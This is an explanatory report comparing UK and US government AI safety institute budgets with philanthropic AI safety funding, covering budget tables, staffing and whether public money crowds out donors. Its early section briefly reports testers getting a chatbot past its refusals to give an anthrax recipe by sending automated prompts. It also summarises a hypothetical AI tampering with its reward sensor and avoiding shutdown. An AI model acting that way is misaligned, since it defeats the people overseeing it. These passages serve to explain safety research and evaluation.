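# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with philanthropic AI safety funding

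## Who pays for AI safety work, and what the comparison is meant to show

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. The companies that build those systems, philanthropists and governments all pay for it. Until 2023 governments paid for very little, and most of the money outside the companies came from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. Britain then set up a government body for AI safety, and the United States and several other countries followed. The comparison is meant to show whether public money has since replaced those donors' funding, added to it, or mostly paid for different work. This matters to people who run research groups in the field because it affects how vulnerable their groups are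 to a change of course by a government or a major donor.

### What counts as AI safety work

The most visible part of this work is testing, or evaluation, which examines what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) describes four experts in a London government building trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it produced a list of materials and a recipe after the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. To test ability, the same institute recently had models from Anthropic and OpenAI carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and the models finished it much faster.

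Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an example of how this could fail. A system that learns by maximising a numerical reward could, if it became capable enough, tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and try to avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its designers set, but not in a way they would want. A related line of research, control, looks for ways to oversee systems that may already be somewhat misaligned.

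Security work covers the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model and the protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Governance research covers law, policy, international coordination and technical ways to check that developers follow rules. The *Request for Proposals* on the subject from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, includes all of these topics. The last category is training researchers through courses, fellowships and mentorship, which funders usually call fieldbuilding.

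Definitions of AI safety differ, and the choice of definition can greatly change a funding total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, counts only research on the risks of advanced AI, such as threats to human existence, and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists privacy harms, biased outputs and disinformation among the new institute's early subjects for testing. The overview cites a rough estimate that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does, if their work on related topics such as transparency and robustness is counted at a steep discount. That estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the discount.

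### The three paymasters

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much they spend on them. The overview estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year in total, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of their safety teams by an average wage, then doubled the result to allow for overheads. The estimate is probably much too low now, because the companies have grown enormously since, and the doubling was based on the accounts of nonprofits, which spend far less on computing.

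Company money also differs from philanthropic and government money because the company decides what its own team studies and publishes. In 2023 the British government complained that leading developers ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems in-house, where outsiders could not verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Companies do pay for some outside research (OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in December 2023), but philanthropy and the state are the two main sources of money for independent work.

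Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, ranked second in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, often to individuals. Some donors are outside effective altruism, including Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

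Governments pay for AI safety work through dedicated institutes and through the agencies that fund university science. Government programmes can also include philanthropic money. Of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation put into a safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

### Effective altruism and the early donors

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Its followers compare causes before they compare charities, which is how Tuna and Moskovitz came to pay for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and AI research. A Forbes India profile said the couple focus on both cheap, proven remedies and long-term risks that could be catastrophic. The name became awkward after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the now-jailed cryptocurrency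 entrepreneur who had been one of the movement's best-known backers, and Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Defining EA-linked funders by the label would therefore miss the largest donor. It is better to define them as funders that people from effective altruism founded, or mainly staff or advise, whether or not they use the name.

These donors funded AI safety early because they judge causes by importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether work on the cause can achieve anything). Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. That probability was high enough for donors who multiply probabilities by stakes. He also considered the cause neglected, because only a handful of organisations worked on the risks, most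 of them connected to effective altruism. Elon Musk, until then the main private funder, had shifted his focus to OpenAI, and interested government funders seemed to operate "under heavy constraints".

Karnofsky acknowledged that tractability was the weak point. Work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile, and publicity about the risks might provoke premature regulation. He answered that philanthropy is suited to backing people and institutions for years before anyone can tell whether the money did any good. A ministry would have struggled to defend such spending to taxpayers in 2016.

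The same donors also put money into AI companies. According to Forbes India, the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Philanthropic money is more independent of AI companies than the companies' own budgets are, but it has not always been fully independent.

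### What an AI safety institute does

The term AI safety institute covers any government body that tests advanced AI systems or researches their risks, whatever its official name. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) uses a narrower definition based on the British, American and Japanese bodies. It describes a technical government institution with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers, whose central work is evaluations and whose other work falls under research, standards and cooperation. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same testing but also enforces a law, so it fits only the wider definition.

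The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was set up to evaluate advanced systems, drive basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Under its founding paper, the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Part of the case for having the state do this work was that evaluations touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

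The AI Security Institute has no power to compel developers to disclose information, so its access depends on what they choose to share. The institute describes its access to the companies' development approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be accurate if the companies discuss their safety methods but not the details of training.

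Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses a third name, in line with the president's recent habit of calling AI "super intelligence", though it still lists an assessment under the CAISI name. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' systems and the state of international competition, and guards against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. Few definitions of AI safety would include those last duties, so even a dedicated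 institute's budget is an imperfect measure of government spending on safety.

### From small grants to large budgets

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of the explicit work on AI safety. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. The Future of Life Institute, a Californian nonprofit, awarded its first round of research grants in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money and partly with Open Philanthropy's. In 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in the field, and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million.

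Large-scale public funding began in April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. In November, around the time of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and the United States announced an institute of its own. Japan followed in February 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* reported that by that autumn nine countries and the European Union had arranged the first meeting of an international network of institutes.

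Both kinds of funding then grew. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025 and, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The AI Security Institute, which had started as a testing body, announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project would fund 60 outside research projects. That July, the British government broke up the institute's parent department and, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

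### Three meanings of "financial base"

The claim that governments have become the main funders of AI safety, or that donors still are, can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The simplest comparison is by share of total funding, which treats whoever pays the most as the field's financial base. It requires figures of the same type and agreement on what counts as AI safety work. A multi-year pledge, for example, can't be compared directly with a department's annual budget. Comparing shares also ignores where the money goes, so a pound that a government institute pays its own staff counts in full towards the government's share.

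That pound keeps no outside organisation open. Organisations depend on a funding source if its withdrawal would force them to close or shrink, and the evidence for this is in individual grantees' accounts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Having that many funders gives it some protection against losing one, but some funders get money from other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so a charity with grants from both had less varied income than its donor list would suggest.

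Influence is the hardest to measure, because it depends on who decides what people work on. Coefficient Giving says that it sees creating missing organisations as part of its job and that it encourages grantees to come back with bigger plans. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving also helps direct money from dozens of AI safety funders beyond its main donors. Governments can influence the field too. AISI publishes a research agenda, gives away its testing software, and reports weaknesses to companies, which then try to fix them. An institute with a modest budget and early access to an unreleased model may shape the field's priorities more than a foundation with ten times the money.

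### What public money might do to philanthropy

Public money might replace philanthropic money, an effect economists call crowding out. For example, a donor may move on to something else once a ministry pays for model testing. Or the donor may give as much as before but matter less, because grantees can now get money elsewhere. EA-linked funders have a particular reason to withdraw, because neglectedness is one of their criteria and generous government funding makes a cause less neglected. Crowding out could occur even if government and philanthropic funding both rose, since donors might have given still more without the government funding.

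Public money might instead add to what donors give, so that the same kinds of work receive more in total. The National Science Foundation's programme is an especially direct example, because it pools public and philanthropic money. But more money does not guarantee more work. Coefficient Giving reports that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. When trained people are scarce, a second funder is partly competing for staff whom the first would have paid anyway, and the two do not compete on equal terms. AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, except to senior leaders, while Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent.

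Finally, governments and philanthropists might pay for different things. The British government intended something like this from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute would concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward. Classified testing is the obvious example. Tuna and Moskovitz pay for policy advocacy and even some lobbying, which is awkward work for a government body. Where they divide the work this way, a cut by one leaves a gap that the other may be unable to fill, however much money it has.

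The effect could also vary by type of work. A government institute with early access to models might make donors' grants for testing less important, share the cost of alignment research with donors, and leave donors to fund almost all the training of new researchers.

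## The UK AI Security Institute's budget since 2023

AISI's budget was £69 million in 2025/26, with £60 million a year planned after that. In the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury promised it another £120 million but did not say how many years the money would cover. The larger sums in news reports, including this one, are not annual figures. The £100 million of 2023 was start-up money, and the £240 million of 2025 is a four-year total.

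British ministers first announce a sum, often a total for several years. The responsible department then sets a budget for each financial year (April to March), and after the year ends, its accounts record the outturn, or actual spending. The announcements for AISI are easy to find and its budgets are clear from 2025 onwards, but its outturn is unclear for the whole period. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AISI until July 2026.

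| Financial year | Announcement | Budget | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Initial £100m for the Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023) | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2024/25 | – | Unclear | Unclear (DSIT recorded no research spending by AISI) |
| 2025/26 | £66m (April 2025) | £66m, later raised to £69m | No separate figure in the overview of DSIT's accounts |
| 2026/27 | First year of the £240m (June 2025) | £60m | Year still running |
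| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | Last three years of the £240m | £60m a year | – |
| Years not stated | Additional £120m (October 2026) | Not yet divided by year | – |

### The missing outturn

If the taskforce and the institute that replaced it spent exactly the first £100 million by March 2025, they averaged £50 million a year, which would fit with the £66 million budget that followed. But ministers may have added money during those two years, or the new institute may have spent slowly while it was still hiring. The £50 million is therefore a guess at the scale of annual spending and can't be used as the actual amount spent.

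The official figure for AISI's research and development (R&D) spending in 2024/25 is zero. During each financial year, departments ask Parliament to approve revised budgets, called Supplementary Estimates. In its memorandum on those for 2025/26, DSIT compared AISI's £69 million for R&D with the previous year's actual spending and reported an increase of £69 million. It explained that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26" and so had no earlier R&D spending to record.

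DSIT must have spent money on AISI in the year for which it recorded nothing. The institute had existed for well over a year by April 2025, and it was already offering research grants in the year with no recorded spending, as the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2025 DSIT (2025) called the £66 million a "continued investment". The most likely explanation is that AISI first got its own line in the R&D budget that month, and that DSIT had recorded its earlier costs elsewhere. They may have been among the "other DSIT programmes", which had an outturn of about £624 million in 2024/25, or among the department's running costs. The memorandum's figures therefore don't show that British spending on AISI rose from nothing to £69 million in a single year.

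The 2025/26 accounts, which DSIT (2026) published in July, do not establish what AISI spent that year either. Their overview divides £15.5 billion among the department's main budget headings and the public bodies it funds. AISI was a directorate inside the department, so the overview includes its spending under a broader heading instead of listing it separately.

The gap matters because budgets and outturns can differ a lot. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds high-risk research, has its own entry. It spent £152 million in 2025/26, about 17% less than the £184 million in DSIT's revised R&D budget for it, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. The same percentage underspend would have left AISI's outturn at about £57 million. However, DSIT raised AISI's budget by £3 million during the year, which suggests AISI came closer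 to its budget, since DSIT would have had little reason to add money if the institute had been struggling to spend it.

### What kind of money it is

AISI has no appropriation of its own, because Parliament votes on totals for whole departments. These include £15.2 billion of capital spending for DSIT in 2026/27, of which AISI's £60 million is 0.4%. DSIT gives AISI's figure in a separate table of R&D spending, which it supplies at the request of a parliamentary committee. It warns that the table is not "a firm spending commitment". Ministers can therefore change AISI's budget during the year without a parliamentary vote on AISI.

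When DSIT published its R&D plans to 2029/30 in October 2025, it said it would move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and cut investments that were not producing the expected results (DSIT, 2025). It described the figures as a guide that would not necessarily match actual spending.

The institute's £60 million a year of capital spending can include researchers' salaries as well as equipment. Capital usually means spending on assets that last beyond the current year, such as buildings or computers. But in its budget memorandum for 2026/27, DSIT (2026) also counts R&D as capital, using the international Frascati definition of R&D, which includes researchers' pay. The department has also recorded the UK Space Agency's corporate staff costs as capital.

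The £60 million may also exclude some of AISI's costs. A directorate normally relies on its department for offices, payroll and legal advice, and DSIT has a separate administration budget for such costs. DSIT also pays separately for the AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers. Any time AISI gets on those machines would be in-kind support and would not appear in its own budget.

AISI's budget will be harder to track for a while, because AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office and all these plans belong to DSIT. When cybersecurity teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2025, the Treasury transferred their budget at the Supplementary Estimates and DSIT restated its figures for earlier years. If the same happens with AISI, its 2026/27 budget will move from DSIT's tables to the Cabinet Office's partway through the year, which could easily be mistaken for a cut.

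### The £240 million is the ordinary budget

In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, presented a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported that £240 million would go to AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The legal news service Out-Law News reported that Reeves had "pledged £240m for the AI Security Institute". A reader could reasonably have taken this as an addition to AISI's existing budget.

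According to DSIT's plans of October 2025, the £240 million is AISI's whole planned R&D budget for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year. Adding it to an annual budget therefore counts the same money twice.

AISI's £240 million covers four years, an average of £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 but capital budgets until 2029/30, and DSIT treats R&D as capital. The period is easy to mistake for three years because Civil Service World's article opened with a different sum, £1.2 billion for digital projects, which does cover three years. Dividing AISI's money by three would give £80 million a year and wrongly suggest an increase on £66 million.

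When divided correctly, the pledge amounts to a cut. The £60 million for 2026/27 is 9% below the first budget for 2025/26 and 13% below the revised one. DSIT wrote in a footnote to its plans that the money would "maintain current operations", and in May 2026 it explained the drop only as being in line with the Spending Review settlement. In neither statement did DSIT explain how AISI would do the same work with £9 million less. The 2025/26 budget may have included one-off costs, or DSIT may have expected the institute to find savings.

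Inflation would cut the budget's value further. If prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a fifth less than AISI's final budget for 2025/26.

The department's other research budgets mostly grew over the same four years. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, was due to rise by 8% in cash terms, and ARIA by more than 80%. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's plan, AISI was the only one with the same amount every year. Until October 2026, the plan for AISI was a small cash cut followed by a slow decline in real terms. The £240 million is therefore weak evidence that governments were steadily taking over funding the field.

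### The additional £120 million

That plan changed in late October 2026, when the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI a few days before the Budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money will pay for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. Professional Security (2026), a trade publication, reported that the Budget included the same sum.

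The timing suggests that the government was responding to events. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had also lobbied for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the result "a welcome win" and described the AI security money as new, but said the Budget's quantum computing money was repackaged.

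The Treasury's notice does not specify which years the £120 million covers or whether it is for capital or running costs. Professional Security and techUK give no years either. The same notice does give a period for the AI Economics Institute, a government research body that studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, which is to receive £23 million "over the next three years". Any estimate of AISI's new annual budget therefore depends on an assumption about timing. The table below assumes that the new money comes on top of the planned £60 million and that the government spreads it evenly.

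| Years covered | Extra money per year | AISI's annual budget in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Four (2026/27 to 2029/30) | £30m | £90m |
| Three (2027/28 to 2029/30) | £40m | £100m |
| Two (2027/28 and 2028/29) | £60m | £120m |

Spreading the money over three years would make sense if it is capital, since existing capital budgets end in March 2030. Two years would fit running costs, because day-to-day budgets end in March 2029. A four-year period would require AISI to spend £30 million more by March 2027, which would be hard because it has to recruit scarce specialists. About £100 million a year from 2027/28 is therefore a fair working estimate, but it assumes the money follows the last Spending Review's timetable, and ministers could choose a different period.

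AISI's total budget is more certain than its annual budget. If AISI gets all the extra money by March 2030, its four-year budget will rise from £240 million to £360 million, a 50% increase. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's budget would rise from about $80 million a year to about $134 million if the extra money is spread evenly over three years. Other security measures in the same Budget, such as £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, are separate from AISI's funding.

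### Staff and computing

DSIT's budget tables contain one figure for AISI each year and do not divide it into pay, computing, contracts and grants. According to DSIT's accounts, AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025/26. If it had about 100, its budget that year came to almost £700,000 for each of them. That is nearly five times the institute's usual salary ceiling of £145,000, so technical salaries cannot explain most of the spending.

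If all 100 earned the maximum, their salaries would cost £14.5 million a year. Assuming pension contributions and employer's taxes add 40%, the total would be about £20 million, or 29% of the budget. AISI also needs managers, policy officials and administrators. Even if it employed another 100 of them on the same terms, which would be generous by civil service standards, staff would cost about £41 million, leaving at least £28 million for everything else. This estimate would need revising if AISI has many more than 200 employees.

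Computing probably takes a good part of the remainder. A safety test can involve running a model many times on the same task, and an AI agent may work for hours on each attempt at a long cyberattack. The result depends partly on how much computing the testers can afford, because a model that fails with a little computing may succeed with more. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests could lead governments and developers to underestimate what models can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

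The institute stands to gain from that argument, but the reasoning is sound. As models become able to work on longer tasks, testing each one thoroughly takes more computing power. With a flat budget of £60 million a year, the institute would have to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or take money from its other work. Part of the extra £120 million may therefore go towards maintaining the current quality of testing.

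Companies may bear some of AISI's costs. DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major developers but does not give their cash value. Free access to a model would be in-kind support that no budget table includes, while if AISI pays the normal price, public money goes to the companies whose products it is testing.

### How much leaves the institute

AISI's grants and evaluation contracts can give independent research groups an alternative to philanthropic money, but payments to a cloud computing company do not help them.

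AISI's Challenge Fund accounts for part of the institute's spending on outside research. According to SC Magazine UK, the fund has £5 million for researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world, in grants of up to £200,000. That is enough for at least 25 projects. If AISI paid out the whole fund in 2025/26, it amounted to about 7% of that year's budget, but the annual share is smaller if the payments run over several years. The Alignment Project and AISI's contracts with evaluation groups add to the share spent on outside research, but the amount is not given in the budget tables.

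Probably well under half of the institute's budget reaches outside safety researchers. Technical staff may take more than a quarter, and the institute also has to pay other employees and cover the computing needed to test more than 30 models. Even if outside groups received a third, that would have been about £23 million in 2025/26. This is a better figure than the full £69 million to compare with philanthropic grants when asking who keeps independent organisations open.

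The £120 million may not raise that share. In describing it, the Treasury mentions testing, research and technical standards but not grants, so AISI could spend most of the increase on its own staff and computing.

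## The budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the $80 million a year that Britain had planned for AISI. The Trump administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and proposals in the House of Representatives range from $20 million to $100 million a year. CAISI can't spend those larger sums until Congress appropriates them. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregated news report from Head Topics.

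The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

### "No less than" and "up to"

CAISI has no appropriation of its own. Its money comes from the scientific and technical research account of its parent agency, NIST. Congress gave that account $1,249 million in fiscal 2026. About $405 million of that was for projects requested by individual members of Congress, leaving $844 million for NIST's own research programmes, including CAISI.

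The committees that write the bill also publish an explanatory statement with directions for each agency, which the fiscal 2026 bill required agencies to follow. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI.

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, of which up to $10 million may go to CAISI, so CAISI is not guaranteed any money. The rest of the $55 million pays for AI work elsewhere in the agency. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), its Information Technology Laboratory drafts AI standards, evaluates generative models and is building a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes.

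Some reports have attributed the whole $55 million to CAISI. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) called it CAISI's largest allocation ever and described it as an operating budget. That figure would make CAISI's budget more than two-thirds of AISI's, but it is closer to an eighth. A letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) correctly separated the $55 million from the $10 million, though it left out the words "up to".

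### What CAISI received and what it spent

| Fiscal year | Request for CAISI | Enacted for CAISI | CAISI's spending | All AI work at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Unclear | $10m initial budget, on weak evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | $51.0m appropriated, $38.2m obligated |
| 2026 | Unclear | Up to $10m | Unclear (about $15m available, with a loan) | $56.0m appropriated, $70.0m in planned obligations |
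| 2027 | $27m ($28m in a NIST presentation) | Unclear | Year still running | $73.0m requested |

The 2024 figure comes from EA Crux Project, an online reference site, and deserves little weight without a budget document to support it. For fiscal 2025, Congress extended the previous year's funding for these agencies for the full year instead of passing a new spending bill. If the 2024 figure is right, the institute probably had about the same amount in 2025.

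The last column comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which reports NIST's spending on AI as a whole. American agencies count obligations, the sums they have legally committed to pay, which are the nearest equivalent to a British outturn. In fiscal 2025 NIST obligated three-quarters of its AI appropriation. The $12.8 million left over was more than CAISI's ceiling for the following year. Unfilled jobs may explain part of the underspending, since NIST had 81 AI positions that year but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff.

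NIST can carry unspent research money into the next year, which is presumably how it planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026 from an appropriation of $56.0 million. CAISI may have received some of the carried-over money, so its 2026 spending could be above or below $10 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million. IFP adds the $10 million from Congress to half of a $10 million loan, which it spreads over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The government made it before renaming the institute CAISI, for the narrower purpose of helping federal agencies evaluate and adopt AI safely. The $15 million is a fair measure of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but the third that comes from the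 loan is temporary.

### The request for fiscal 2027

NIST has published two totals for CAISI's proposed budget. Its budget submission would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June 2026, NIST's budget director and policy director described a rise "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M" (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

NIST's budget for all AI work would rise by $17.0 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the request. Of this, $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would cover higher costs for existing AI work. Gates and Szakal appear to have added the full $17.0 million to CAISI's base, so $27 million is the better figure.

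NIST does not explain why the base is $11 million when Congress set a ceiling of $10 million. It may have added the $0.947 million adjustment to the $10 million and rounded up, in which case the $28 million includes that adjustment twice. Or it may have given CAISI an extra $1 million, since NIST's AI budget of $56.0 million was $1 million above the floor. The difference is too small to affect a comparison with AISI or philanthropic funders.

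About $11 million of the increase (separate from the $11 million base) would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Checking a model for American values has little to do with safety, so even the $27 million would overstate what the United States plans to spend on safety through CAISI.

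NIST also said that with the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier systems in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. These targets now look doubtful at either level of funding. In November, Head Topics reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its regular assessments, and attributed the halt to a lack of leadership and a change in oversight. Congress had begun asking about the halt in August.

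Pay and benefits for new staff account for $5.1 million of the increase, a little under a third. Research contracts would receive $3.0 million, services from other non-federal suppliers $2.1 million, communications and utilities $1.9 million, equipment $1.8 million, and grants $0.8 million. The increase would mainly expand CAISI's own capacity, since outside researchers could expect at most about $3.8 million a year in new contracts and grants, and some of that may go to companies.

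### What Congress has done with the request

The House's version of the fiscal 2027 spending bill includes $725.4 million for NIST's research programmes, according to a June summary by Gates and Szakal. This is $3.8 million less than the administration requested and $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026. The summary has no separate figure for CAISI. The House total could cover the proposed increase for CAISI, but only if NIST's other programmes were cut slightly more than the administration requested.

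The fiscal year began on 1 October, but Congress was still working on its spending bills well into November. Senate appropriators released their Homeland Security proposal on 12 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a temporary law that keeps agencies near the previous year's funding. For CAISI that would mean about $10 million, which matches the November report. The $27 million should therefore still be counted as a request.

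Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. If the outgoing Congress doesn't finish NIST's budget, the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will decide how much of the request to grant.

### How many people the money pays for

NIST's budget documents give staff numbers for its AI work as a whole but not for CAISI alone. They show 93 positions in fiscal 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff. The request would add 34 positions to expand CAISI, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Because hiring takes time, NIST expects the new positions to be equivalent to only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

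IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate of CAISI's current size. IFP puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contracts, grants and computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. CAISI may spend its money differently, and the estimate leaves out borrowed staff. Still, CAISI is probably much smaller than AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, and the 34 new positions could double CAISI's size.

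NIST may have difficulty recruiting the scientists and engineers, for whom it budgeted salaries of about $144,000 and $169,000. AISI's usual salary ceiling is worth about $195,000, and IFP assumed the same amount for a typical technical employee at CAISI. IFP argues that senior researchers and team leaders would need still more, which NIST could offer only through special pay rules.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. One left within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department told Axios that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

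### Borrowed experts and free access

CAISI can do more than its budget alone would allow because other organisations lend it expertise. It chairs a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, with specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. Their own agencies pay these specialists, so the American government's total spending on AI testing, including this in-kind support, is larger than any figure for CAISI.

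Under agreements with CAISI, frontier developers give it privileged access to their models before and after release, according to NIST's presentation. They also waive their terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to break the models' safeguards. In return, CAISI shares its results with them in confidence to help them improve those safeguards. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. These arrangements have no published cash value.

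Outside research organisations share private benchmarks and data with CAISI. Its partners include the nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI systems, and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, as well as the research institute RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These collaboration agreements are not evidence that CAISI pays its partners.

IFP lists several ways the administration could find more money without waiting for Congress. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff without charge. The Commerce Department could use a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. NIST could also move money from its other research, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible. But the "up to" wording makes it hard to move much in fiscal 2026, and the spending law restricts transfers between programmes. IFP calls the borrowed staff and sales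 to other agencies piecemeal, and doubts that they would support even a minimal version of the centre.

Congress could also give philanthropists a way to fund work at CAISI by passing the EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports. The act would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST, including at CAISI. IFP still expects appropriations to pay for CAISI's core work.

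### Proposals to enlarge the centre

IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the administration's request. This minimal version would run basic evaluations for critical risks but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Carrying out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan related to preparing for advanced AI would cost $84 million. That is nearly the same as AISI's planned budget, but the figures are not independent because IFP checked its staffing estimates against AISI's.

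Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led efforts to put CAISI into law, reached a similar conclusion, saying it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, but neither his remarks nor Obernolte's included a funding commitment.

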